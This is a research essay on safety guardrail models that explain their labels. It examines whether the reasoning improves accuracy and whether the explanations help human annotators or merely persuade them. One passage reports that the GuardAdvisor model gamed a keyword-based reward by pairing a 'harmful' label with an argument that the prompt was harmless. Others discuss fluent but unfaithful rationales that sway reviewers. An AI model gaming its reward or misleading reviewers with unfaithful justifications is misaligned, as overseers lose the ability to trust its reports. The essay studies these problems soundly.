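# Human evaluation of guardrail models' explanations: do they help annotators judge correctly, or only persuade them?

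## Guardrail models, their rationales and what a human study can measure

A guardrail model is an AI model that checks the text going into and coming out of another AI system, usually a chatbot, and labels it safe or unsafe under a written policy. Companies run one alongside the chatbot to stop a dangerous request before the chatbot answers it, or a harmful answer before anyone reads it. Many earlier guardrails returned little more than a label, but many newer ones also write a few sentences explaining it. Their developers say these explanations make the labels more accurate and easier for people to understand.

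An annotator is a person who labels content under a policy, whether a crowdworker or a professional moderator. Annotators may adopt a guardrail's label after reading its reason because the reason pointed out something they had missed, or only because it was well written and would have been just as persuasive in defence of the wrong label. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases if they record only how often annotators agree with the guardrail.

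### What goes in and what comes out

A guardrail can receive the policy, the prompt (what the user wrote) and the response (what the AI system wrote back). It can output a label of safe or unsafe, the policy category that an unsafe text violates, and a rationale, which is its stated reason for the label. Developers also call the rationale a critique, an explanation or a reasoning trace. *THINKGUARD* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as taking guidelines *G* and a text *x* and returning safe or unsafe, the categories of *G* that an unsafe *x* violates, and a short explanation *e*.

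The policy is the newest of these inputs. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional safety classifier learns to separate safe from unsafe content using thousands of examples that people labeled under a policy, without being given the policy itself. With gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, the developer supplies the policy as text alongside the content and can change a rule without retraining the model. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy of 400 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words), divided into instructions, definitions, criteria and examples close to the boundary. In the guide's sample output, a post that breaks a hate-speech rule is marked as a violation, with the numbers of the rules it breaks, a confidence level and a one-sentence rationale: "Content compares a protected class to animals, which is dehumanizing."

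Many current guardrails give no reasons. Shieldstral, from the French company Mistral, answers a yes-or-no question about the content with a single token, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes another model that takes a policy and returns only scores, fast enough for live chat. Generating reasons takes time and computing power, so developers need some benefit to justify adding them.

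Guardrails also make many mistakes, so it matters what their readers do. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guardrails that receive their policy as text, tested 10 frontier language models and 5 specialised guardrails and reports that they remain far from reliable, especially where one rule depends on another. OpenAI tested its own models on a hard version of the task, with several policies at once and credit only if the label was right under every one. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model got 46.3% of items right by this standard.

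### Where people meet the rationales

Some people see guardrail explanations while labelling data. In *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), three annotators were given the guardrail's explanations while rechecking the labels in test sets. Far more people could see them while reviewing flagged content. Social media companies remove posts automatically when their systems are confident, and send the other flagged posts to trained moderators, along with posts that users report (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024, *Explainability and Hate Speech*). The same moderators handle appeals from users who think the system was wrong. At a hackathon for gpt-oss-safeguard in December 2025, one team built an "appeals copilot" to help staff with this work (Chang, Jernite and Shen, *Open Collaboration in Action*).

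Another use of rationales is auditing past decisions. Osprey is a rules engine from ROOST, a nonprofit that builds open safety tools. OpenAI says that when a company connects gpt-oss-safeguard to Osprey, Osprey logs the policy category and the model's rationale for each decision.

Moderators and auditors need different things from a rationale. A moderator needs to label a post correctly, so any true and relevant remark will help, wherever it came from. An auditor needs to know why the system produced its label, so a rationale that helps the moderator can mislead the auditor if it doesn't reflect the system's actual reasons.

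### Two claims about accuracy

When a developer says that reasons improve accuracy, they may mean that writing reasons helps the guardrail label more accurately or that reading them helps the annotator do so, and either could be true without the other.

Researchers can test the claim about the guardrail without human readers. They can train one base model on the same data with and without reasoning, so that only the reasoning differs, and score both versions. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) uses this same-base comparison as its main method. Testing the claim about the annotator requires at least two groups of people, one that sees the guardrail's label with its rationale and one that sees only the label (the label-only condition). Without the label-only group, researchers cannot separate the effect of the rationale from the effect of seeing a label at all.

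Developers tend to conflate the two claims. OpenAI writes in its guide that requiring a rationale makes the model reason more carefully, and also that the model's explained decisions can reduce the mental load on moderators and increase trust. It cites no study for either claim. Wen and colleagues likewise say that explanations make a guardrail's decisions easier to interpret and trust. But their experiments score the guardrail's labels, and the ability to explain appears as a tick in a table comparing models. Trust is also a poor stand-in for accuracy, because people who place more trust in a wrong label are more likely to accept it.

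### Reasons before the label, reasons after it

Language models write one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so the order of the rationale and the verdict matters. The guardrail in *HazardAuditor* (2026), built for AI agents that operate computers, writes its rationale first, which makes the rationale part of the input to the verdict. ThinkGuard first picks the label *y* from *P*(*y* | *x*, *r*), where *x* is here the prompt and *r* the response. It then writes an explanation that also depends on *y*, so the explanation cannot have influenced the label. Wen and colleagues chose this order so that a user in a hurry can take the label and skip the explanation.

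A single model can reason before it answers and also justify its decision afterwards. gpt-oss-safeguard first works through the policy in a separate reasoning channel. Its answer may then include a "rationale" field, for which OpenAI advises developers to have the model "decide, then justify briefly". A moderator who sees only that field is reading a justification written after the decision.

Reasoning that a guardrail writes before its label may shape that label, but the order alone doesn't show that it did, so this needs a separate test. GuardReasoner, which reasons first, was trained on reasoning written by GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct labels along with the prompts and responses, so the training examples are justifications of a known answer, placed before it. The teacher models for OmniGuard, a guardrail for text, images, video and audio, also had the correct label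 when they wrote its training critiques. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless calls the critique an "intermediate representation" of the model's decision process.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness

Researchers on explainable AI have long separated two properties that are easy to confuse. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the reasoning that really produced the model's output. Neither depends on whether the output was right. They also discuss usefulness, which for a guardrail is how much the rationale improves the annotator's own performance. If *A* is the share of annotators' final labels that are correct, then

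usefulness = *A*(label and rationale) − *A*(label only).

A harmless example shows how much the three can differ. A user asks a chatbot, "How do I kill a child process in Linux?" Linux is an operating system, a child process is a program that another program has started, and "kill" is the ordinary command for ending it, so the question is safe. A guardrail might still label it unsafe under a rule against violence towards minors. If the same guardrail also flagged "Frost may kill the child's tomato plants", that would suggest that the label comes from "kill" and "child" appearing close together. Here are three rationales that might accompany the label, judged for an annotator who has never used Linux.

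| Rationale shown with the wrong label | Convincing? | Faithful? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The user asks how to kill a child. The mention of Linux is a thin disguise for a request about violence against a minor." | Yes | No | No |
| "The words 'kill' and 'child' appear close together." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "In Linux, a child process is a program started by another program, and 'kill' ends it. The request breaks the rule on violence against minors." | No | No | Yes |

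The disguise story is fluent and gives the annotator a reason to distrust "Linux", the one word that might have prompted a second look, but it had nothing to do with the label. The remark about the two words sounds weak as a justification, but it is useful because it shows the annotator how little the flag rests on. The last rationale's conclusion does not follow from its explanation, and the explanation played no part in the label, yet it supplies the fact that the annotator lacked. A rationale can also be faithful but have no other merit. An accurate printout of the numbers inside the model would show what produced the label but help almost nobody. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a faithful explanation may be too technical to act on.

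The yes and no entries are guesses about one kind of reader. A programmer, for example, would not find the disguise story plausible. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that researchers should measure plausibility separately for readers with different expertise. In their example, a medical explanation full of technical terms may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flaw in it.

The disguise story supports its label, since both amount to "unsafe", so a check for consistency between them finds nothing wrong. But the rationale misreads the policy, because a process is not a minor. *ConsisGuard* (2026) adds the requirement that a guardrail's rationale apply the policy correctly as well as support the decision. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy the developer supplied.

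Plausibility and faithfulness require different kinds of study. Asking people how good a rationale is measures plausibility, even if the question uses the word "faithful". Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. To test faithfulness, researchers have to look at the model's behaviour, for instance by changing the input (as in the tomato plants example above) or by checking whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do on other inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used the prediction test and found that models' explanations of themselves raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, so at least some of these explanations contain information about how the model behaves.

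An explanation's usefulness does not show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its outputs by highlighting random meaningful words when it is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these explanations because highlighted punctuation would warn them of an error, but they would learn nothing about how the system worked.

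Measuring usefulness requires counting correct labels. Suppose 80 of 100 annotators in the label-only condition correctly overrule the flag on the Linux question, but only 60 of 100 do so after reading the disguise story. The rationale's usefulness on this item is then minus 20 percentage points. An equally persuasive rationale might well have scored plus 20 on an item that the guardrail had labelled correctly. A study therefore needs both correctly and incorrectly labelled items, and the researchers need to know which are which.

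### Gold labels, and whose view counts as correct

Researchers score accuracy against gold labels, which they treat as correct. Most of these labels originally came from people, who disagree and make mistakes. Developers sometimes check a sample. For *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), a doctoral student and an undergraduate in computer science each checked whether the label was correct and the explanation fitted it for 128 items of a training set. One agreed with all 128, and the other with 127. This is reassuring about that set, but the check was small and did not measure whether the explanations helped anyone label.

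Accuracy is harder to measure when the participants are professional moderators. In the study by Calabrese and colleagues, Snapchat moderators who saw only the posts scored between 73.13% and 92.13% against the gold labels. But crowdworkers had supplied those labels, whereas platforms treat moderators' own decisions as the truth, so some of the moderators' apparent errors may have been correct judgments of mislabelled posts.

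Rationales can also influence the gold labels used for testing. Liu and colleagues sampled test cases that GuardReasoner had supposedly got wrong and had annotators relabel them while seeing its predictions and explanations. On a yes-or-no question, any change to such a label turns a GuardReasoner error into a correct answer. After the corrections, the largest GuardReasoner model's F1 score (a measure that combines missed harms and false alarms) for harmful prompts rose from 81.09 to 89.92, while the score of a rival, Llama Guard 3, rose from 68.47 to 69.37. Liu and colleagues take the gains as evidence that the explanations help people find bad labels. They may be right, since public test sets do contain bad labels. But persuasion would have produced the same pattern, and the annotators' 93.8% agreement with one another does not rule it out, because they had all read the same explanations.

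Gold labels also require a correct answer, so usefulness, as defined here, makes sense only under prescriptive labelling. Annotators then apply the policy whatever they think of it, and a label is wrong if it misapplies the policy. In descriptive labelling, they report their own view instead. An annotator who says the Linux question breaks a rule against violence towards minors has made a mistake. The same annotator can truthfully say that the wording is unpleasant, and no rationale could show that answer to be an error. Calabrese and colleagues chose the prescriptive approach because a platform has to make one decision about each post.

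Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that in hate-speech detection, annotators' backgrounds and values lead them to label and explain the same content differently. A vague policy leaves room for those differences. OpenAI advises policy writers to avoid words like "generally" and "usually", and to send ambiguous cases to a person.

### Three views of what the reasons do

Developers of reasoning guardrails mostly hold that writing reasons improves the guardrail's labels, and that reading those reasons helps people understand and judge better.

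A second view is that explanations mostly persuade. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which people often found a model's explanations persuasive even when its prediction was wrong. Calabrese and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues (2023) observed that wrong explanations could persuade annotators to change their minds about whether a post was hate speech.

A third view is that the effect of an explanation depends on what it contains. Calabrese and colleagues showed 25 moderators either a general paragraph of policy or the post with the offending words marked and labelled. The general paragraph made no difference to their speed, and many ignored it unless they were in doubt. The marked-up posts made them 7.4% faster. Neither changed their accuracy significantly.

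## The case that reasoning makes a guardrail more accurate

Developers of reasoning guardrails argue that reasoning reduces the mistakes made by guardrails that output only a label. Wen and colleagues say that label-only guardrails miss cleverly disguised harmful requests and flag harmless questions on sensitive subjects. They compare such a guardrail to a person answering on instinct, which psychologists call fast thinking, and argue that one trained to think slowly will make fewer mistakes of both kinds. Liu and colleagues add that older guardrails rely on a fixed list of harm categories, whereas a guardrail that reasons in words can describe a harm missing from the list.

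The Linux question shows how reasoning might help. If a guardrail first writes "a child process is a program", that sentence becomes part of its input and makes "safe" the more likely label. When Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, reason step by step before labelling, its average F1 over four benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 71.2 with no extra training. The gain varies by model. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o rose from 73.7 to 78.6, but the older GPT-4 rose only from 79.6 to 79.9.

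Training a guardrail to write critiques could also make it more accurate. A label only marks a text as unsafe, while a critique can also identify the part that breaks the rule. By learning to write critiques, a guardrail might learn distinctions that improve its labels even when it writes no critique. The rationale it shows annotators may therefore have contributed nothing to the label they are checking.

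### How ThinkGuard learns from critiques

Wen and colleagues began with BeaverTails, a public dataset of prompts and chatbot responses that people have labelled by type of harm. They gave a stronger model (GPT-4o or a version of DeepSeek-R1) each prompt and response with its label, and asked it to explain the label in a fixed format.

They then trained Llama Guard 3, an existing guardrail from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on 15,000 of these examples. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

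*L* = *L*(label) + *L*(critique)

The label loss is −log *P*(*y* | *x*, *r*), which is large when the model gives a low probability to the gold label *y* for prompt *x* and response *r*. The critique loss is the sum of −log *P*(*c*ₜ | *c*₁ … *c*ₜ₋₁, *x*, *r*, *y*) over the tokens *c*ₜ of the stronger model's critique. It is large when the model gives a low probability to that critique, given the prompt, response and label. Training on both losses updates the same weights, so what the model learns from the critiques can carry over to its labels.

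Since ThinkGuard writes its critique after the label, any gain in accuracy must come from training.

### GuardReasoner and GuardAdvisor

GuardReasoner writes its reasoning before its label, and Liu and colleagues trained it in two stages on about 127,000 examples. In the first stage, the model learned to reproduce GPT-4o's reasoning followed by the gold label. In the second, they sampled several answers to each item and kept the items the model got right only some of the time, which they assumed lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe. They then trained the model to prefer correct answers, along with their reasoning, to incorrect ones, and gave more weight to items with more errors. Only the label determined whether an answer was correct, so a bad argument that reached the right label still counted as a good example.

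GuardAdvisor, the model built for *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, writes the label first, but its training does check the explanation. An early version of the reward counted keywords shared with a reference answer, and the model learned to exploit it. It could call a prompt harmful, argue that the prompt was harmless, and still score well. The developers replaced the keyword count with a language model judge. The judge gives a reward of 1 if the output has exactly one valid label, the label is correct, and the explanation agrees with both the label and the reference explanation, and 0 otherwise. This should make contradictions rarer, but when GuardAdvisor mislabels a new prompt, its explanation will probably support the wrong label.

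GuardAdvisor's average accuracy was 90.52%, compared with 90.57% for Granite Guardian and 90.37% for WildGuard. GuardAdvisor's developers scored the other two guardrails only on a harmful-or-harmless label. GuardAdvisor's test was stricter because its explanation also had to match its label. But the three models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show what the explanations contributed. The developers' ablation (a test that adds or removes parts of the training) varied the data in the reward stage and didn't include a model trained on labels alone.

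GuardAdvisor also writes its explanations for a chatbot to read. It adds the explanation to a risky prompt and passes both to the chatbot instead of blocking the prompt. On prompts with typos and similar noise, the chatbot's answers with the explanation won 63.1% of comparisons against its answers without it, and lost 34.3%. A warning without an explanation might have worked as well, but the developers did not test one. A human study without a label-only condition has the same gap.

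Some guardrails still write their reasoning before their verdict. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes one that takes its policy as text, writes one overall analysis, and then lists the rules that the content breaks.

### What the critiques added to ThinkGuard

Wen and colleagues' main result is a gain of 16.1 percentage points in accuracy on BeaverTails over Llama Guard 3. The baseline is Llama Guard 3 as Meta released it, so the gain combines the effect of the critiques with the effect of extra training on BeaverTails labels. But they also trained Llama Guard 3 on the labels alone, and in an appendix they tested a version that writes its explanation before its label.

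| BeaverTails score (%) | Llama Guard 3 as released | Trained on labels alone | ThinkGuard (label, then critique) | Critique, then label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.2 | 79.1 | 81.2 | 78.1 |
| F1 | 64.5 | 83.7 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| Macro F1 | 49.4 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 69.3 |

The labels alone account for about 14 of the 16 points, and the critiques for about 2. F1 is lower with critiques than without them, but macro F1, which weights rare and common categories of harm equally, is one point higher.

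ThinkGuard does better on text unlike its training data. Its average F1 over four benchmarks is 74.8, against 72.3 for the version trained on labels alone. Nearly all of this gain comes from Toxic Chat (63.5 against 56.0) and WildGuardMix (78.7 against 73.8), while the scores on OpenAI's moderation benchmark are almost equal. Neither version trained on Toxic Chat or WildGuardMix, so the critiques may have helped the model apply what it had learned to unfamiliar text. The tables don't show how much scores vary between training runs, so the 2-point gain on BeaverTails could be chance, though the 7.5-point gain on Toxic Chat is less likely to be.

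The only version that deliberates before deciding, shown in the last column of the table, did worse on every measure than the version trained on labels alone, which weakens the slow-thinking argument. Any benefit ThinkGuard got from critiques would have come from training on them.

### Same-base comparisons disagree

Liu and colleagues report much larger gains from reasoning. Their 8-billion-parameter model averaged an F1 of 67.5 when trained on labels alone and 84.0 after both stages of reasoning training. But the 67.5 looks suspicious, because their 1-billion-parameter model scored 74.7 when trained on the same labels, and the larger model scored 78.9 when it learned from only one of the four datasets. A larger model usually does better than a smaller one given the same data, so the label-only training may have gone badly.

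In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Dongbin Na repeated the comparison with the same training corpus, scoring method and 1-billion-parameter base model, Llama 3.2 1B. Na trained one version to write GuardReasoner's reasoning and then the label, and another to write only the label. Averaged over three training runs, F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. Liu and colleagues' label-only version of this base model had scored 74.7, and their first stage of reasoning training had raised that by 6.3 points. Na's label-only version beat theirs by slightly more than that, so a weak baseline could explain the whole reported gain at this size. The released GuardReasoner 1B, with both stages of training, scored 82.05 in Na's tests, only 0.63 points above Na's label-only version.

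Na's evidence has limits too. Na's conclusion extends the finding to models with 3 billion parameters, but the only test at that size compares GuardReasoner 3B with a different kind of model. The 1-billion-parameter versions also trained for only one pass through the data, with most of their weights frozen. Learning to reason takes more training than learning to give a label, so fuller training might have favoured reasoning. On a second base model, T5, reasoning lowered F1 from 80.02 to 72.97, but Na treats this only as supporting evidence because T5 may be prone to errors that build up over long outputs.

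*Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA, found a modest benefit from reasoning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the WildGuardMix dataset with and without reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. They gave DeepSeek-R1 the gold labels, but filtered out reasoning that was repetitive or rambling or that mentioned those labels. Average F1 on standard safety benchmarks rose from 83.2 to 84.1 with reasoning. F1 rose most on two of the harder test sets, from 87.9 to 93.8 on XSTest and from 72.4 to 79.3 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. It fell on five of the nine test sets, including a drop from 81.2 to 77.0 on the responses in Aegis 2.0.

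The gain was larger on policies that the guardrail had not seen in training. Average F1 on two benchmarks of custom policies rose from 84.5 to 87.8, mostly because of CoSA, a benchmark whose policies can contradict ordinary safety rules. In one CoSA setting, a game in which slurs may be acceptable, F1 rose from 72.0 to 86.5. To do well on such a policy, a guardrail has to apply the policy's text rather than just recognise offensive words, and writing out its reasoning might help it do that.

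This result did not carry over well to a smaller base model, Gemma 3 4B. Sreedhar and colleagues describe the same trends for that model, but their table shows its F1 on custom policies rising only from 83.1 to 83.4, while its score on standard benchmarks rose from 80.7 to 83.0.

The table below gives the average F1 scores for these comparisons. Each row uses its own test sets, so only the difference within a row is informative. For Liu and colleagues, the table gives results from the first stage of training, which is the closest match to the other comparisons.

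| Comparison | Base model | With reasoning | Labels alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 8B | 74.8 | 72.3 | +2.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, first stage | Llama 3.2 1B | 81.0 | 74.7 | +6.3 |
| *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* | Llama 3.2 1B | 81.35 | 81.42 | −0.07 |
| Sreedhar and colleagues, standard benchmarks | Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 83.2 | +0.9 |
| Sreedhar and colleagues, custom policies | Llama 3.1 8B | 87.8 | 84.5 | +3.3 |
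| Sreedhar and colleagues, standard benchmarks | Gemma 3 4B | 83.0 | 80.7 | +2.3 |
| Sreedhar and colleagues, custom policies | Gemma 3 4B | 83.4 | 83.1 | +0.3 |

### Learning from reasons without writing them

Sreedhar and colleagues also trained a model that can answer with or without reasoning. Half of its training examples included reasoning, and a marker at the start of each example indicated whether to produce it. With Llama 3.1 8B, the model did just as well on the standard benchmarks with reasoning switched off (F1 of 84.7) as with it switched on (84.6), and both scores beat the 83.2 of the model trained only on labels.

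This fits the ThinkGuard results, where critiques helped even though the model wrote them after its label. But switching reasoning on also raised some scores. The two-mode model scored 86.8 with reasoning and 85.5 without it on custom policies, and the smaller Gemma model scored 83.0 with reasoning and 81.6 without it on standard benchmarks. Still, when a developer reports that reasoning made a guardrail more accurate, the gain may come from training, in which case it would remain even if nobody ever saw a rationale.

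Long rationales brought little benefit either. The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 shorten its reasoning from around 300 tokens to a single sentence of about 15, and a model trained on these sentences matched one trained on the full reasoning on standard benchmarks. It scored lower on custom policies, at 85.4 against 87.8. Full reasoning made labelling 170.7% slower than giving a label alone, and one sentence made it 34.9% slower.

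Sreedhar and colleagues also claim that reasoning guardrails need less training data. A model trained on 5,000 examples with reasoning matched one trained on the full dataset. But they report no label-only model trained on equally few examples, so reasoning may not explain the result. In Na's tests, a label-only model trained on a quarter of the GuardReasoner data reached an F1 of 81.43, less than two points below its score with the full data.

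### Recall when false alarms must be rare

Average F1 can hide a problem for a company that blocks messages automatically and can tolerate few false alarms. A guardrail gives a probability with its label, so the company can raise the threshold for blocking until the guardrail flags only 1% of safe messages. Recall is then the share of unsafe messages it still catches.

Na built LeanGuard, a small label-only guardrail with 395 million parameters. It is an encoder, a type of model that reads the whole text at once and scores each label without generating any words. At this threshold, LeanGuard's recall was 44.8%, against 10.1% for the reasoning guardrail. If 100 of 10,000 messages were unsafe, each guardrail would raise 99 false alarms, but LeanGuard would catch about 45 of the unsafe messages and the reasoning guardrail about 10.

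The two models also differ in design and original training, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study at Apple, comes closer. It compares Llama 3 8B, trained on GuardReasoner's data, when it reasons before labelling and when it answers directly. Recall at the 1% threshold was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without. Reasoning did raise overall accuracy, as its advocates claim, but at the default threshold the model with reasoning wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe texts, which would mean about 1,500 false alarms in the example above.

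Chegini and colleagues trace the loss to overconfidence. They stopped the model after each token of its reasoning and measured the probability that it would answer "unsafe" at that point. For one safe message, this probability rose from 9% to 99% over the course of the reasoning. When a guardrail gives both its wrong and its right labels a probability near 100%, no threshold can separate them. Wrong answers given without reasoning more often had middling probabilities, so a stricter threshold could screen them out.

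The same thing happened with QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model that the researchers had not trained for safety work. Its recall was 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if at least 90% certain raised recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on one benchmark, but direct answers still did better overall. Averaging the scores from both modes was the researchers' most promising remedy, but they tested it on detecting made-up answers rather than unsafe content.

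The disadvantage of reasoning shrinks as the permitted rate of false alarms rises. A company that sends flagged messages to moderators can permit more false alarms than one that blocks messages automatically, so the disadvantage matters less to it. But its moderators then have to catch those false alarms, many of which the guardrail will have labelled with near-certainty.

### Why the results differ

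Na's comparison used different base models and training data from Sreedhar and colleagues'. A model with 1 billion parameters may write worse reasoning than one with 8 billion, and so gain less from it. But size can't fully explain the difference in results, because Gemma 3 4B gained more on standard benchmarks than the larger Llama model. The quality of the reasoning in the training data may also matter. Sreedhar and colleagues generated theirs with a model built for reasoning and filtered the output, whereas Na used GuardReasoner's training examples, which came from GPT-4o.

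Scoring also affects the averages. A third of Na's overall score comes from refusal detection (telling whether a chatbot declined a request). Liu and colleagues call this task relatively simple, and it leaves little for reasoning to improve. Na also weights each test set by its size. XSTest, where Sreedhar and colleagues found one of their largest gains, makes up less than 6% of Na's score for responses, compared with a quarter of theirs. But OpenAI's moderation benchmark makes up about a quarter of Na's score for prompts, so the weighting can't explain why the gain on that benchmark didn't appear in Na's results.

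The difficulty of the benchmarks seems to me the likeliest explanation.

Harmful and harmless texts are easy to tell apart on the standard test sets. Na found that a single score, computed from LeanGuard's internal representation of a text, ranked a random harmful text above a random harmless one about 93% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning therefore has little to add on these test sets. Na also reports evidence that the guardrail determines its verdict before it writes the reasoning.

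Na expects reasoning to help where a policy takes several steps to apply, combines rules or requires looking something up. *AdaGuard* gives an example in which one rule may forbid an AI agent from attempting an operation while another forbids completing it, so a failed attempt breaks only the first rule. Sreedhar and colleagues' gains on custom policies with Llama 3.1 8B are consistent with Na's expectation. They are also compatible with Na's results, which did not cover custom policies. Reasoning may add nothing on familiar categories of harm and still help a guardrail apply an unfamiliar policy.

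### What a readable rationale is worth

Even if reasoning adds no accuracy, a company may still want it. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* concedes that a readable rationale has value for an operator who audits decisions, and that a company may knowingly accept the extra computation. Na estimates that a reasoning guardrail needs about 100 times as much computation as LeanGuard. As a compromise, the paper suggests running a label-only guardrail and generating a rationale afterwards, only when someone asks for one. This would need much less computation, but an auditor would be reading an explanation that played no part in the decision.

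Wen and colleagues did not test ThinkGuard's explanations on readers. A table in their paper marks both ThinkGuard and another guardrail, Aegis Guard, as explaining their decisions. But in one of the paper's examples, Aegis Guard responds to a conversation about why old people smell with the label "unsafe", followed by a news story about Indian politics.

In Liu and colleagues' relabelling exercise, people read the model's explanations, but no comparison group worked without them. The researchers acknowledge that the exercise mainly measured whether people agreed with the model after reading its reasoning, which they call a "crude proxy for explainability".

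## The case that explanations help annotators, if they supply what annotators miss

Annotators make mistakes for different reasons. Someone who doesn't know what a child process is needs a definition, while someone skimming a long conversation may only need a pointer to the sentence that matters. If explanations help by supplying this missing information, whether they work depends on their content. They should help most on items that people often get wrong, do little for annotators who already know what they contain, and do harm when they are incorrect.

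Researchers have tested whether explanations help people judge correctly, but mostly with explanations other than guardrail rationales. Participants judged social media posts, chatbot conversations or exam questions with help from experts, language models or the researchers. Some participants improved a lot, but how much of that improvement came from the explanations depends on what the comparison group saw.

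### Spelling out what a post implies

The idea behind *BiasX* (2023) is that hurried moderators judge a post by its vocabulary, so they miss prejudice expressed without rude words and block harmless posts that use them. An explanation that spells out the prejudice, or notes that there is none, should reduce both kinds of mistake.

The researchers had 454 crowdworkers each judge the same 30 posts. Ten posts were easy, ten were subtly toxic and ten looked toxic but were harmless. The researchers chose the 20 hard posts from those an automatic classifier had got wrong, keeping ones that at least two researchers thought were difficult but had a clear answer.

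Each worker saw one of four versions of the task. One version had no explanations, and another gave only the name of the social group the post targeted. The other two had full explanations, one set written by the researchers as experts and the other by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. For a toxic post, a full explanation named the targeted group and the implied stereotype. For a harmless complaint about the rain that contained a swear word, the explanation might be "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate".

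The expert explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the subtly toxic posts, 7.7 points on the harmless posts that looked toxic, and 4.7 points overall. They could help little on the easy posts, which workers with full explanations of either kind got right at least 97% of the time. Without explanations, 60.3% of workers failed to flag a subtly toxic post that implied a stereotype about transgender people. Each kind of full explanation raised the share who flagged it by about 20 points.

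GPT-3.5's explanations raised accuracy on the subtly toxic posts by only 2.4 points. The table below suggests why by comparing how often each set of explanations was correct with how often the workers who read them were correct.

| Posts | GPT-3.5 explanations correct | Workers correct | Expert explanations correct | Workers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly toxic | 60.0% | 56.4% | 100% | 64.1% |
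| Harmless but toxic-looking | 90.0% | 77.7% | 100% | 80.1% |
| Easy | 100% | 98.0% | 100% | 97.0% |
| All 30 | 83.3% | 77.4% | 100% | 80.4% |

Even the 2.4 points are doubtful. If the workers with expert explanations scored 64.1% after gaining 7.2 points, then the workers without explanations scored 56.9%, slightly better than the GPT-3.5 group. The paper may have scored the two results differently, or GPT-3.5's explanations may not have helped on these posts.

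Some explanations made annotators less accurate. GPT-3.5 described one implicitly toxic post as harmless, and only 39.8% of the workers who read that explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who had no explanation. A current model would probably misread fewer of these posts, but its explanations would mislead annotators in the same way when it did. The GPT-3.5 group also didn't seem to notice that their explanations were worse than the expert group's. About 77% of them said the explanations made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, compared with 78% of the expert group.

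The main weakness of *BiasX* is that it had no label-only condition. An explanation that names a stereotype implies that the post is toxic, and one with the phrase "without prejudice or hate" implies that it isn't. The expert explanations were right about all 30 posts, so a worker who followed them would have made no mistakes. Showing workers only the label "toxic" or "not toxic" might have raised accuracy just as much.

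The condition that showed workers only the name of the targeted group comes closest to filling this gap. Harmless posts have no target, so the format showed "N/A" for them, which also revealed the label. Seeing the name did not improve accuracy. Workers took about 4 seconds longer per post, and 56% of them found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those who read full explanations. This is some evidence that the fuller text matters. But a model generated the names, so the fair comparison is with the GPT-3.5 explanations, whose benefit was small and uncertain. There is no such control for the larger gain from the expert explanations.

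The gold labels also reflect the researchers' definition of toxicity. The more liberal workers scored higher than the more conservative ones on all three kinds of post. They may have been better at spotting prejudice or agreed more with the researchers about what counts as toxic.

### Marking the words that matter

Professional moderators already know the policy, so they should have less use for an explanation of it. Calabrese and colleagues found this with their 25 Snapchat moderators. Each judged 2,400 posts: 800 with no explanation, 800 with the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with the offending words marked and labelled. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the labels would identify "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. The researchers varied the order of the three settings and rotated the sets of posts between them.

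Posts with no explanation took 18.14 seconds to judge on average, and marked-up posts took 1.34 seconds less. That saves about 18 minutes over 800 posts, which take about four hours to judge. Showing the rule without marking any words changed the average time by only 0.02 seconds. Both the rule screen and the marked-up screen presented the post as a violation, so comparing them is close to comparing a label alone with a label and a rationale.

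Nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster with marked-up posts, 13 showed no significant change and three became slower. Those three had all started with the marked-up posts, so they may still have been getting used to the material, which many moderators said was unlike their usual work. In a survey afterwards, 21 moderators preferred the marked-up posts. Fifteen said they used the markings consistently, while only two said the same of the written rules.

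These explanations were better than a model could have produced at the time. The best available system had an F1 of about 53 at generating them, so the researchers used explanations from the dataset and corrected some by hand. They also planted errors in each setting, where 10% of the posts broke no rule and another 10% were real violations, paired with a wrong explanation if the setting showed explanations.

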